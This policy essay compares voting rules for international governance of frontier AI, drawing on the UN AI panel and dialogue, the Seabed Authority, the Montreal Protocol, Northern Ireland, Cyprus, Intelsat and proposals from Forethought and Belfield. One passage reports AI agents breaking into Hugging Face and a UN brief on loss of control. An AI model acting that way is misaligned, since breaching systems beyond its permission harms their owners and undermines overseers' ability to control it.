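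The American delegate called the two bodies a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to the expert Russia had nominated, citing his links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank.

The majority could safely ignore both objections because it was asking for little. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) give the two bodies narrow tasks, and the United Nations' *FAQ* confirms that neither can regulate anyone.

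| Body | What it may do | What it may not do |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific Panel (40 experts with three-year terms) | Review existing research, publish a yearly report and shorter briefs, and update the General Assembly | Prescribe policy, set or enforce rules, or cover military AI |
| Global Dialogue (governments, companies, researchers and others, for up to two days a year) | Discuss cooperation, share practices and hear the Panel's report | Regulate, enforce, or cover military AI |

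The United States had little reason to stay away, since neither body could order it to do anything. A White House adviser spoke at the first Dialogue, held in Geneva in July 2026 with delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The meeting's formal product was a summary by its two chairs. Diplomats from the countries that chair the 2027 session will consult governments on "common understandings", which would feed into a wider UN review but would not bind anyone. Tanner and colleagues note that the Dialogue has a mandate for only that one further session.

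The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has been more useful than its limited powers might suggest. In September it published a brief on the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), concludes that stopping this incident does not show that people can reliably control such agents. If its members had needed Washington's approval, the Panel might never have existed to examine an American company. But the General Assembly gave it no right to demand records from a laboratory, so it depends on what companies and other investigators choose to publish.

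### If the outvoted bloc refuses

The usual objection to majority rule is that a powerful bloc may refuse to join, and will leave or ignore the result if it loses an important vote. Forethought tentatively suggests that the International Seabed Authority, which governs deep-sea mining, lost the United States as a member because developing countries would not accept weighted voting in 1994. Without the United States, a regime for frontier AI would lose most of the computing power it was supposed to govern.

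Supporters of majority rule can reply that vetoes do not guarantee compliance either, since a government may break a promise it freely made. They can also argue that leaving the regime has drawbacks, especially if members trade chips or share models. Both replies are fair, but they are strongest when the losing government can accept the outcome of the vote. A government that believes an AI limit endangers its security will weigh the drawbacks of leaving against the danger of staying, and it may well have a strong alternative outside the regime.

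Majority rule is better limited to procedure, technical matters and findings of fact. Procedure includes when the members meet, whether a proposal goes on the agenda and how long a bloc has to reply to a complaint. Losing a procedural vote does a bloc little direct harm, while a veto over procedure would let it prevent discussion of everything else. The EU's scientific panel on AI adopts its rules of procedure by simple majority of its members, according to the European Commission's *Article 8 Rules of procedure* (2025).

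A mathematical argument also supports majority voting on findings of fact. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet showed that if judges decide independently and each is right more often than wrong, a majority of them is more reliable than any one judge, and adding judges makes the majority more reliable still. Suppose five experts must decide whether a developer exceeded the compute limit, and each is right 80 per cent of the time. A majority of them will be right about 94 per cent of the time. If all five must agree before reporting a breach, they will detect only about 33 per cent of real breaches (0.8⁵). But they will almost never accuse an innocent developer, whereas a majority will wrongly accuse about 6 per cent of innocent developers.

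This argument fails if the judges follow orders or copy one another. Governors at the IAEA vote on instructions from their capitals, and their votes on Iran seem to reflect alliances more than 35 independent readings of the evidence. An AI regime would do better to leave findings of fact to experts who serve in a personal capacity, as the UN panel's members do, and let governments decide how to respond.

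Experts have interests too. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, four of the UN panel's 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology companies. A critique in Tech Policy Press urges the panel to disclose each member's interests. China would immediately raise these corporate ties if the same experts had to judge an American laboratory.

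The experts' own decision rule matters as well. Governments approve the summaries of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, and the Council on Foreign Relations notes that approval has become harder as the subject has become more political. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed that an advisory council seek consensus on the UN AI panel's final report but approve it by a two-thirds majority if necessary. The UK government's procedures for a separate international report on AI safety let the chair decide when the expert advisers cannot agree. That is quick, but few governments would let one chair decide whether they had broken a treaty. A majority vote of the experts, with dissents published, would be easier to defend because outsiders could see how close the judgement was.

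Deciding what counts as technical is the hardest part. Russia, China and Iran argued before the September vote on Iran that the IAEA had no legal basis for reporting on the country and risked "politicizing" a technical matter. The resolution's sponsors saw themselves as enforcing the agency's technical findings. Either side of a dispute can apply the word "technical" to whichever procedure it prefers.

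Measurement raises the same problem for a compute limit. Suppose the limit is 10²⁷ FLOP and a majority decides that developers must also count the computation they use to generate artificial training data. A run that used to count as 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP might now count as 1.2 × 10²⁷ and become illegal, although nobody voted to lower the limit. The treaty could prevent this by requiring the members to raise the limit by the same factor as the run's count, here 1.5, whenever they change the method. That would not be perfectly neutral, since some developers use far more artificial data than others. But it would stop a majority from making large cuts by changing the method, so a bloc that wanted such a cut would have to propose a lower limit.

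### The first two tests under majority rule

When Blocs B and C propose to cut the compute limit from 10²⁷ to 10²⁶ FLOP, they outvote A by two to one under a simple majority rule with one vote per bloc. A's planned run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP then becomes illegal.

A's response matters more than the vote. If A carries out the run anyway or leaves the regime, the new limit no longer restrains the most advanced laboratories. B would then have little reason to obey a limit that its main rival ignores, and C might be the only bloc still complying. A limit of 5 × 10²⁶ that A accepts could therefore restrain more training than a limit of 10²⁶ that A rejects. B and C would still have more bargaining power than under consensus, because A would know that they could pass the lower limit.

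A double majority like the EU's would produce a different result. Suppose a proposal needs the votes of two of the three blocs, and those voting for it must hold at least 65 per cent of the blocs' total computing power. A has 60 per cent, B has 25 and C has 15. B and C together have only 40 per cent, so the cut fails. A and C have 75 per cent, so their proposal to inspect B's data centre passes. B would see before signing that this rule protects A's laboratories but not B's data centre, and would probably reject it.

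Under a simple majority, A and C can also order the inspection over B's objection within the two weeks they have. The regime could first ask its experts what the electricity readings show. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second and takes 1.2 kilowatts including its cooling, a site that drew 350 megawatts for 100 days could have carried out about 10²⁷ FLOP. The experts could establish that by majority, but they could not tell from the electricity alone whether the chips had been used to train one large model or to answer questions for millions of customers, which is why A and C want to go inside.

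If B still refused, the members could follow the IAEA Board's example and treat the refusal itself as the breach. They would need to prove only that B had received a valid order and kept the inspectors out, not what had happened in the building. Even governments friendly to B would find that hard to deny, though they might abstain. But the inspectors would still be outside, and B's operator could use the delay to move equipment and delete records.

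## Power sharing that requires agreement in each group

A concurrent majority falls between majority rule and a veto for every member. The regime's founders sort the members into groups, and a proposal passes only if it wins a majority in every group. This lets each group block proposals that most of its members oppose, without letting a single state do so alone.

Posner and Sykes call this arrangement cameralism, because it resembles a parliament in which each chamber must approve a law. The older name, "concurrent majority", comes from John C. Calhoun, a nineteenth-century senator from South Carolina who wanted the slaveholding states to be able to block federal measures they disliked. His cause shows that a group's power to protect itself can serve bad purposes.

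### Three groups of five

Suppose 15 states are divided into three groups of five, and a proposal needs three votes in each group. If 12 states support it but the three opponents all belong to one group, the proposal fails because only two members of that group voted for it. If only two states in that group object, the proposal passes by 13 votes to two, whereas under unanimity a single objection would block it.

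Where the opponents sit matters more than how many there are. Six opponents cannot stop a proposal if there are two in each group.

The policy scale from earlier shows the effect on deadlock. Suppose the five states in one group have ideal policies of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, while those in a second group range from 3 to 7 and those in the third from 5 to 9. Under unanimity, the states could not change any existing policy from 1 to 9. Under a concurrent majority, they could not change those from 3 to 7. This range is narrower because a majority in each group supports a change only if the group's middle member does, so the states at the extremes cannot block anything alone. Under a simple majority of all 15, they would be unable to change only a policy at 5.

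This advantage depends on states in the same group voting differently from one another. If each of the 15 states independently has a 90 per cent chance of supporting a proposal, it passes about 97 per cent of the time, against 21 per cent under unanimity. But if the members of each group always vote alike, the groups act as three voters, each with a veto, and the proposal passes 73 per cent of the time (0.9³).

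### The seabed council

The International Seabed Authority, which governs mining on the seabed beyond national waters, has used a version of this rule since the 1990s. Every party to the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea is a member. Its 36-member Council makes most of the important decisions. The United Nations' *1994 Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI* divides the Council as follows.

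| Group | Seats | Chamber for voting |
|---|---|---|
| Large consumers or importers of the minerals | 4 | Their own |
| Largest investors in seabed mining | 4 | Their own |
| Major exporters of the same minerals from land | 4 | Their own |
| Developing states with special interests, such as islands and landlocked countries | 6 | Shared with the developing states in the next row |
| States chosen for regional balance | 18 | Developing states join the chamber above; the others have none |

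The Council first tries to reach consensus. If that fails, a decision of substance needs two-thirds of the votes cast, and no chamber may have a majority against it. When all 36 members vote, any 13 opponents can block a proposal, and so can three opponents in a chamber of four. This rule is milder than the one in the invented example, because a chamber does not have to approve a proposal. An even split in a chamber does not block it, and a government can help it pass by abstaining.

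By contrast, if the Authority's expert commission recommends a mining plan and the Council does nothing, the plan normally takes effect after 60 days. The Council can reject the plan only by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority in each chamber (Pew Charitable Trusts, 2023). Two of the four investor states could therefore save a plan that the other 34 members wanted to stop.

Some of the largest decisions are made by consensus instead of through the chambers. The original 1982 rules, in the United Nations' *Part XI. Section 4. The Authority*, require consensus for mining regulations, recommendations on sharing the revenue, and amendments to this part of the Convention. The 1994 agreement kept that requirement. If a member would formally object to a proposal, the Council's president must set up a conciliation committee of up to nine members, which has 14 days to look for a text that everyone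 can accept.

The Council has worked on its commercial mining regulations for many years without finishing them. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026) reports that forty-six countries now want a moratorium or a precautionary pause, while others complain about the delay. Chambers cannot resolve this dispute because any one Council member can object.

The Authority's Assembly, where every member has a vote, cannot simply take over the Council's decisions either. Wolfrum (1995) observed that many questions need the agreement of two bodies, one to propose and the other to decide. On any matter the Assembly shares with the Council, it must act on the Council's recommendation or send it back. This stops the developing countries from using their numbers in the Assembly to bypass the chambers.

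The Assembly also avoids votes that its rules allow. Chile proposed a general policy on protecting the marine environment, but three sessions in a row ended without consensus on it. Some opponents thought it would undermine the Council, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–25 July 2025* (2025). Two-thirds of the Assembly can adopt such a proposal once efforts at consensus have failed. But votes are unusual, and RNZ (2024) described even the 2024 election of a new secretary-general as "a rare vote".

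### An offer the United States signed but never ratified

The 1982 rules had the same kinds of seats but no chambers. Decisions on many important questions needed three-quarters of the votes, so the United States would have needed nine other Council members to block one. The United States and most other industrial countries refused to join. The 1994 agreement reduced that number from nine to two, as long as the two sat in the same chamber as the United States.

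It also reserved a seat for the United States without naming it. The consumers' chamber must include the state that had the largest economy on the day the Convention entered into force, if that state wants the seat. Because the date is fixed, the United States would keep the seat even if China's economy overtook its own. As further concessions, negotiators dropped production limits, compulsory transfers of mining technology and a duty to help pay for the Authority's own mining company.

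The United States signed the agreement on 29 July 1994, the day after its adoption, and President Clinton sent it to the Senate with the Convention on 7 October (US Senate, *United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea*, 1994). The full Senate has never voted on it. Ratification needs two-thirds of the senators voting, and in 2012, 34 senators said they would vote against it, which was enough to defeat it.

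This record does not fit well with Forethought's tentative suggestion that the Authority lost the United States because developing countries rejected weighted voting. The American government accepted the voting rules, but a blocking minority at home then kept the country out. The same concessions worked better with Germany, France, Japan and Britain, which had all joined by 1997.

The Authority's members still reserve a seat for the United States. In July 2026 Italy won a place in the consumers' chamber on the understanding that it would give up the seat if the United States joined.

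The United States is instead pursuing its outside option. A 1980 law lets the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) license American companies to explore and mine the seabed in international waters, according to Perkins Coie's *Critical Minerals At A Critical Point* (2026). In April 2025, Trump ordered the government to speed up these licences. In January 2026, NOAA merged its separate reviews of exploration and commercial mining, according to S&P Global's *US finalizes rule to fast-track deepsea mining in international waters* (2026).

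The leading applicant is the American subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm. NOAA has certified one of its applications to explore. Conservation groups sued on 30 September, alleging that the agency kept the relevant documents from the public (Center for Biological Diversity, *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit*, 2026).

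NOAA expected to decide by mid-December on a combined application to explore and mine, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). Approval would only move the application into environmental review, as PJ Media's *Trump Put Seabed Mining on the Fast Track* (2026) notes. In November the US government also leased more than 31 million acres off American Samoa for exploration, but Inside Climate News' *Trump administration sells first deep-sea mining leases for 19 cents an acre* (2026) describes these as American waters, where the Authority has no jurisdiction.

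At the Authority's July session, many members said that mining outside the Convention would break international law. The United States replied that it had not yet approved any application. The members then failed to reach consensus on asking the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea for an advisory opinion. Greenpeace alleged that the American application drew on data that subsidiaries of The Metals Company had gathered under the Authority's exploration contracts, which would mean the company had used the regime to prepare for mining outside it.

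Extra voting power can persuade a great power's negotiators to sign a treaty, but it gives the legislature little reason to ratify if the country can get what it wants alone. An AI treaty would probably need the same two-thirds vote in the Senate, and the United States has a much stronger alternative to a treaty in AI than in seabed mining, which is not yet a commercial business. The other members also made most of the 1994 concessions without securing American membership in return, because the new rules applied to everyone whether or not the United States joined. The founders of an AI regime could make special voting rights take effect only when the country concerned has ratified.

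### The ozone treaty and the environment fund

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is a closer parallel to a compute limit. Its parties can tighten the schedule for a chemical the treaty already covers, and the change binds all of them without further ratification. If consensus fails, Article 2 allows a vote.

At first, such a change needed the support of two-thirds of the parties voting, and those supporters had to account for at least half of the parties' consumption of the chemicals. This allowed a few large consumers to block a change, much as votes weighted by computing capacity would. An amendment agreed in London in 1990 kept the two-thirds requirement but replaced the consumption test with a requirement for separate majorities of the developing countries and of the other parties. Developing countries make up about three-quarters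 of the parties and could reach two-thirds alone, so the second majority protects the richer states.

China and India joined after the London meeting. But that meeting also created a fund to help developing countries pay for substitutes, and the money may well have mattered more to them than the voting rule.

The Global Environment Facility, which finances environmental projects in poorer countries, uses a different kind of double majority. Under its founding instrument, a formal vote of its Council needs the support of 60 per cent of the participating countries and of countries that have provided 60 per cent of the contributions. Donors that provided just over 40 per cent of the money can therefore block a decision, and so can just over 40 per cent of the countries. The rule combines the equal votes that developing countries wanted with the weighted votes that donors preferred. Like the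 EU's double condition, it has no fixed groups, so governments never have to declare which group they belong to.

Both bodies work by consensus in practice, and formal votes on substantive matters have been very rare, if any have occurred. Their success is therefore weak evidence that a concurrent majority can settle a bitter dispute. The rules may still have influenced the bargaining, since each side knew it could not win by numbers alone. The ozone negotiators also had advantages that AI negotiators lack. Industry was developing substitutes for the chemicals, and the largest producers were not in a military race to make more of them.

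### Power sharing inside divided states

Political scientists have studied group vetoes mostly within countries. Arend Lijphart, a Dutch-American political scientist, argued from the late 1960s that deeply divided societies could remain democratic if their leaders shared power. He called such systems consociational and identified four features of them.

| Feature | Inside a country | Possible equivalent for frontier AI |
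|---|---|---|
| Joint executive | The main groups govern together | Each group has a seat on the body that runs the regime |
| Mutual veto | A group can block decisions on its vital interests | Each group must approve a new compute limit |
| Proportionality | Groups share public posts and money by size | Groups share inspectors' posts and the budget |
| Autonomy | Each group runs matters such as its own schools | Each group regulates AI that stays below the limit |

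Donald Horowitz, an American scholar of ethnic conflict, objected that such systems reward politicians for appealing only to their own group. A leader with a guaranteed post gains little by winning support from other groups.

Northern Ireland has tested both views since the Good Friday Agreement of 1998. Members of its Assembly register as unionist, nationalist or other. Certain key decisions need cross-community support, which means either a majority of the whole Assembly and of both unionists and nationalists, or 60 per cent of those voting, including at least 40 per cent of each side. The First Minister and deputy First Minister hold equal power, and if one resigns the other loses office too.

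The arrangement is still in place and large-scale violence has not returned, but walkouts and suspensions left Northern Ireland without a working executive for a total of more than nine years between 2002 and 2024. During those periods, the British government or civil servants ran public services.

Cyprus had a similar system when it became independent in 1960. The president was a Greek Cypriot and the vice-president a Turkish Cypriot, and each could veto decisions on foreign affairs, defence and security. Turkish Cypriots made up about 18 per cent of the population but held 30 per cent of the seats in parliament. Tax laws needed separate majorities of the Greek and Turkish members, so eight of the 15 Turkish members could stop a tax that the other 42 members of parliament supported.

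They used this power in 1961, partly because the government had not given Turkish Cypriots the share of public posts that the constitution promised. In November 1963, President Makarios proposed 13 constitutional changes, including abolishing the vetoes and the separate majorities. Fighting began the next month, and the joint government collapsed. The island has been physically divided since 1974, when Turkey invaded after a coup backed by the Greek junta.

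Several differences could explain the contrast. Voters in Northern Ireland approved their agreement by referendum, while Greece, Turkey and Britain had largely settled the Cypriot constitution among themselves. Northern Ireland's two communities were also closer in size, which made it harder for either to see the other's veto as an unfair privilege. When power sharing stopped in Northern Ireland, Britain could keep hospitals and schools running, whereas in Cyprus the outside guarantors took opposite sides.

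An AI regime would resemble Cyprus more closely in this last respect, because no higher authority could take over if the United States and China stopped cooperating. The comparison fails in other ways. A community inside a country usually has to share streets, taxes and a police force with its neighbours, whereas each bloc already has its own territory, laws and army, and can leave much more easily. States can also change alliances faster than people change communal identity. But blocs need to share far less than communities under one national government do, so they could survive a long deadlock on most subjects, although not on a compute limit that loosens every year.

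### A council of three groups

A council for frontier AI might have 15 seats, divided into three groups of five. The United States would be in one group with four allies, perhaps Britain, Japan, Canada and Australia. China would be in another with four partners, perhaps Russia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos. Five other states, such as India and Brazil, would form the third. New rules would need a majority in each group.

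The third group would not add to the deadlock if its middle member wanted a policy between those the American and Chinese groups preferred, because the gridlock interval would be the same as with two groups. The interval would widen if the third group wanted a stricter limit than both, as countries that use frontier AI without building it might.

Neither leading power would like the voting rule in its own group. For example, four allies could outvote the United States, which would need two of them to block a proposal. The founders could reduce this problem by giving each leader two votes. Each group would then have six votes and need four to pass a proposal, so a leader could block one with the help of a single ally. A formal veto for each leader would be simpler, but it would largely recreate the council of two.

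The leaders would then compete mainly over who joins each group. Each would like to place an ally in its rival's group, where one dissenting vote matters most, so each group would need some power to refuse applicants. But a leader that can choose or expel its partners will fill the seats with followers who vote as it does, and the concurrent majority would then in effect give it a veto.

These labels can decide a vote, as they did in Northern Ireland in November 2001. David Trimble, a unionist, failed to win re-election as First Minister even though about 70 per cent of the Assembly supported him, because slightly more than half of the unionists voted against him. Days later, three members of the Alliance Party, which belongs to neither community, registered as unionists so that he could win. A country could change the result of a vote in an AI council in the same way, by moving from the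 third group to the American one.

The Seabed Authority has a more orderly way of filling the seats in each group. Its Assembly lists the countries that meet the criteria for each group, and each group nominates its own candidates. A country that qualifies for several groups can represent only one. Council members serve four-year terms, although groups can agree to rotate seats sooner. An AI council could similarly let states choose a group at fixed intervals and prevent a leader from removing a partner mid-term. That would protect a partner that voted against its leader, at least until the next election.

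Political groups could also harden the division they are meant to manage. A country such as Singapore or Indonesia might want good relations with both powers, and joining one power's group could damage its relations with the other. Group categories also tend to last. The 1982 seabed rules reserved seats for "Eastern European (Socialist)" states. The 1994 agreement dropped the word "Socialist" but kept a place for Eastern Europe's largest economy, which Russia still holds.

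Forethought distinguishes political blocs, which the UN's trade and development body formalised in 1964, from functional blocs. The Seabed Authority's first three chambers are functional. Italy and Russia, for example, now sit in the same chamber because both are large consumers or importers. An AI council could similarly divide states into developers of frontier models, suppliers of chips and equipment, and users.

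Functional groups would let American allies oppose the United States without joining a Chinese camp. But China would probably share the developers' chamber with the United States and several US allies, and it might never find enough partners there to block a proposal. China would have good reason to insist on political groups, so these look easier to agree on at the start, though functional groups would probably work better in the long run.

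### The first two tests with groups

Suppose the invented Blocs A, B and C are each in a separate group with four partner states, and every member has one vote. The groups led by B and C approve the cut in the compute limit from 10²⁷ to 10²⁶ FLOP, but A votes no in its own group. The cut still passes if three of A's four partners support it. If A had two votes, all four would have to support it.

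A and C therefore compete for the votes of A's partners. C can offer them better terms on chipmaking machines, and A can offer them cheaper access to its models. If A keeps enough of their votes, the result is the same as with a veto. If it expects to lose too many, it has reason to offer the compromise limit of 5 × 10²⁶ itself. A could leave the regime after losing the vote, but would find it harder to dismiss the limit as a rival's scheme when its own partners had voted for it.

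In the second test, A and C want to inspect a data centre in Bloc B. If each member has one vote, B and two of its partners can block the inspection. If B is barred from voting on its own case, the same two partners can still block it, because a majority of the remaining four members is three.

The Seabed Authority's wording would help more. If a proposal passed unless three members of a group opposed it, B would need two partners to block it when B could vote and three when it could not. Partners that depended on B could also abstain without stopping the inspection.

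The founders could go further and copy the rule for mining plans. An inspection recommended by the regime's experts would then go ahead unless two-thirds of the council, including a majority in every group, voted within a few days to stop it. B could not win that vote against the groups led by A and C. The same rule would open A's data centres to inspection whenever the experts had doubts about them, so A might be as reluctant as B to agree to it.

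## Coalitions that start small and admit others

Every rule discussed so far depends on the rivals agreeing on a regime before it begins. In a coalition model, a few willing states found the regime and write its rules without that agreement, then admit other states that accept the rules.

The best argument for starting with a small coalition is that it changes the choice a reluctant government faces. If all governments negotiate together, one that dislikes the draft can hold out and keep what it had if the talks fail. Once a coalition exists, that government must either join or stay outside a group that controls chips, large markets and the revenue from shared models. Staying out is now worse than it was before the coalition formed, so the government may accept rules it would have refused in negotiations among all governments.

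Founders can also begin with stricter rules. On the policy scale from earlier, where 0 means no limit on training and 10 a full halt, the invented Blocs A, B and C want 2, 5 and 9. If there is no limit at the start, all three can agree only on a policy weaker than 4. B and C alone could settle anywhere from 5 to 9, but their agreement would do little until A joined, because A has the leading laboratories. If A and C were the founders, leaving out B would save time but would not break any deadlock, because B's preferred policy lies between theirs.

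The founders also need to be large enough to attract other members. In an invented example, three outside countries would lose 30, 45 and 60 units by obeying the coalition's rules. Each would gain one unit from joining for every per cent of the world's AI market that the coalition already controls, and would add another 15 per cent to that share. If the founders control 35 per cent, the first country joins and raises the total to 50, so the second joins and raises it to 65, and then the third joins. If the founders control only 25 per cent, nobody joins.

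### How Intelsat shared power

The best precedent is Intelsat, which the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded in August 1964 to own and run a global system of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recounts that the United States kept the talks away from the UN because it feared Soviet delay and pressure for one vote per country there. The Europeans bargained as a bloc, and the United States insisted on including Japan, Canada and Australia as a counterweight. The founders signed only two years after Congress passed the law committing the United States to an international system.

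The founders signed an interim agreement, published in the UK Treaty Series as *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966). Each member's quota set its share of the costs, its share of the ownership and its number of votes. The founders based the quotas on expected telephone traffic. This included long-distance domestic calls, so calls to places such as Hawaii and Guam raised the American share.

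The governing committee had to seek unanimity first. If that failed, the number of votes it needed depended on the subject.

| Decision | Votes needed |
|---|---|
| Ordinary matters | A majority of the votes cast |
| Fourteen listed matters, including satellite design, budgets, charges, large contracts and launches | The largest member's votes plus 12.5 |
| Design, budgets, contracts and launches for the first global system, after 60 days without a decision | The largest member's votes plus 8.5 |

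The United States was the largest member, with about 61 of the 100 votes, which was enough to decide ordinary matters. On the listed matters it needed partners with 12.5 votes, and members with more than 26.5 of the other 39 votes could block it. Canada, Australia and Japan together had 8.5 votes, according to Forethought. The Europeans could therefore delay a launch for 60 days, but after that the United States could go ahead with the support of those three countries. A committee meeting also required members with 8.5 votes besides the largest member's, so the United States could not hold a valid meeting alone.

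The agreement allowed newcomers up to 17 per cent of the votes in total and reduced every founder's share in proportion. Forethought reports that the United States started with 60.1 per cent and was guaranteed at least 50.5. These figures are slightly inconsistent, because a 17 per cent cut would reduce 60.1 to 49.9. The starting share was probably nearer 61, which would have left the United States with a bare majority.

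The cap on newcomers protected the American majority, but it did not protect the collective veto that the founding allies had negotiated in 1964. With 17 votes, the newcomers could supply the 12.5 that Washington needed, so the allies would lose their veto if the newcomers all sided with the United States. Founders of an AI coalition who want to keep a veto would have to tie it to their own consent, because newcomers may later supply a fixed number of votes.

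### What the United States gained by accepting limits

The allies accepted American control partly because the United States promised to renegotiate. The interim agreement, published in the UK Treaty Series, required the committee to report on permanent arrangements by January 1969, and the members hoped to have them in force a year later. The interim rules would continue until the permanent ones took effect. This default favoured the United States, which according to Forethought tried to keep the interim agreement for as long as possible. The permanent agreement took effect only in February 1973.

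Intelsat's permanent agreement capped the American share of the votes at 40 per cent, however much the United States used the system. The United States could no longer win an ordinary majority vote alone, although it could still block anything that needed more than 60 per cent. COMSAT, an American company, lost its role as manager after a transition that ended in 1979. Members also gained a procedure for setting up separate regional systems.

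By then the United States had most of what it wanted. Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965, achieved global coverage in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing, and kept a near-monopoly on international communications satellites for over a decade. The United States had also wanted satellites in high orbits that stay above one point on the ground, because they needed only simple ground stations and could serve developing countries. The likely alternative was a private system run by the American telephone company AT&T, which would have used lower orbits and served mainly rich customers. The United States had its greatest influence in the years when the members chose the technology.

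The American government could probably have built the satellites alone. But it needed other governments to allow ground stations on their territory and to reserve radio frequencies, which were allocated by an international body where each country had one vote. A system imposed by Washington would also have been poor propaganda in the Cold War. The government valued these gains from cooperation more than the freedom to act alone.

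Intelsat is less useful as evidence about how rivals would behave. The Soviet Union had little reason to race to build an international satellite system, since most of its long-distance communication was domestic, and its own organisation, Intersputnik, stayed small. Armed forces kept separate satellites. China has far stronger reasons to build frontier AI, and a coalition that limited training would require its members to make a sacrifice that Intelsat's members never had to make.

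In 1964 everyone expected the American lead to shrink, so the allies had reason to accept a poor deal at first and wait for a better one. The first country to build very capable AI may instead pull further ahead, and it would then have less reason to give up votes when the interim agreement ends.

### Forethought's project

Forethought's proposal for a joint project to build AGI, in which the United States would hold 52 per cent of the votes, adapts the Intelsat bargain. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, along with the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which supply essential parts of the chip industry. The proposal leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make China more likely to join. China, Taiwan and the EU could join later, as could companies worth more than $1 trillion.

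The project would hire one or more AI companies to do the work and would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. Members would promise not to use more than 10²⁷ FLOP to train a model outside the project without its approval, and to accept checks that any such model could not do much of the work of AI research. Half of the data centres would be in the United States, and the founders would share shutdown switches and pieces of the encrypted models.

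A major decision would need the support of six of the nine founders as well as two-thirds of the votes, so any four founders could block one. Examples are the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, or the four intelligence partners. The United States could block one alone, because the others would have at most 48 per cent of the votes.

How much the vote requirement would restrain the United States depends on which shares count. The founders would own 67 per cent, countries in good standing 10 per cent, and buyers in the open sale 23 per cent. Companies would have no votes.

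| Shares that carry votes | Total | American share of the votes | Further points the US needs for two-thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 100 | 52% | 14.7 |
| All except half the open sale, which companies buy | 88.5 | 58.8% | 7 |
| All except the whole open sale | 77 | 67.5% | None |
| Only the founders' shares | 67 | 77.6% | None |

The third row could apply even before companies buy any shares. The project would sell the 23 per cent in stages, so if only issued shares count, the United States would have more than two-thirds of the votes on the first day. Its share would fall below two-thirds once other countries had bought more than one percentage point. The last row would apply if non-member countries received a share of the profits without votes, which the proposal also leaves open.

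The draft treaty attached to Forethought's proposal gives the allies less protection than the main proposal does. It allocates votes in proportion to equity and gives companies none, but it is unclear whether nonvoting shares still count toward the total. It also requires only two-thirds of the votes for major decisions and omits the separate condition on founders. If nonvoting shares don't count, the United States could make every major decision alone, including amending the treaty.

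Restoring the founders' condition would give the allies much more influence. If only founders voted, a major decision would need the United States and any five of its eight allies. The United States could come anywhere from first to ninth in the order of declaring support, and it would be pivotal in the last four places. Its Shapley-Shubik index would therefore be 4/9, or 44 per cent, compared with 100 per cent without the condition, and each ally's would be about 7 per cent.

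The draft treaty's list of major decisions covers the choice of laboratory, the release of models, enforcement and amendments. Its most important omission may be changes to the training compute limit of 10²⁷ FLOP. The project could change that limit by ordinary vote, so the United States could raise or lower it for every member without any ally's support. Allies that care about the limit would need to add such changes to the list.

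Forethought calls the proposal work in progress and expects many of its details to be wrong. Negotiators could close all of these gaps in a few sentences, but the United States would have to agree, and each fix would remove some of the control that is meant to attract it to the project.

### Partners without votes

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a partnership in which American allies would have no votes. Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, considers consensus, equal votes and votes weighted by money, and concludes that each could cause gridlock or leave the United States outvoted. He expects the United States to decide after informing or consulting its allies and the participating companies.

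Allies would get their influence from negotiating terms before they joined and from being able to leave. Belfield compares the arrangement to the F-35 fighter programme, in which the United States leads and allies receive work and access in tiers that partly reflect what they pay. Every ally would have a power index of zero, but one that supplied an essential part could still harm the project by leaving. Because the data centres would be in the United States, a departing ally would withdraw its money and future supplies but leave behind the chips already installed.

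Belfield compares his allied project with a purely private one and a purely national one on seven qualities. He ranks it best on legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, low risk of misuse and avoiding an adversarial race, but last on feasibility. These rankings are one author's judgement, and the five favourable ones depend partly on allies being able to restrain the United States. Without votes, allies could do that mainly by threatening to leave.

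He pairs the partnership with two wider institutions. An International AI Agency would set safeguards and check whether countries regulated frontier AI properly. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, countries that make advanced chips would refuse to export large numbers of them to any state the agency had not found compliant. Only the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would need to take part at first. They could begin with a register of each chip's owner, which six companies could fill in, and then add random audits to catch smuggling.

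The agreement would affect few buyers. Belfield and his colleagues estimate that the most advanced AI chips are less than 1 per cent of high-end chips. They are also hard to stockpile because they soon become outdated. The threat to cut off supply would therefore remain effective as long as the members stayed ahead.

A country outside the agreement could try to smuggle chips, train more efficiently or build its own industry. In 2024 Belfield thought that Chinese self-sufficiency was years if not decades away. He also argued that his agreement would be better for China than the existing export controls, because China could regain access by meeting published conditions. The United States has since allowed sales of the H200 under licence, but it can change that policy at any time. A standing rule would be more useful to a buyer who believed that the members would apply it fairly.

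### Shareholders instead of members

A government could also buy a say in AI development without joining a coalition. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) suggests leaving development to one or more companies whose shares people and governments around the world could buy. In its main example, the company is American, and foreign governments, including rivals, may own shares up to a limit such as 20 per cent for any one country. The American government would promise not to seize the company but could still forbid a product or halt development until the company met safety standards.

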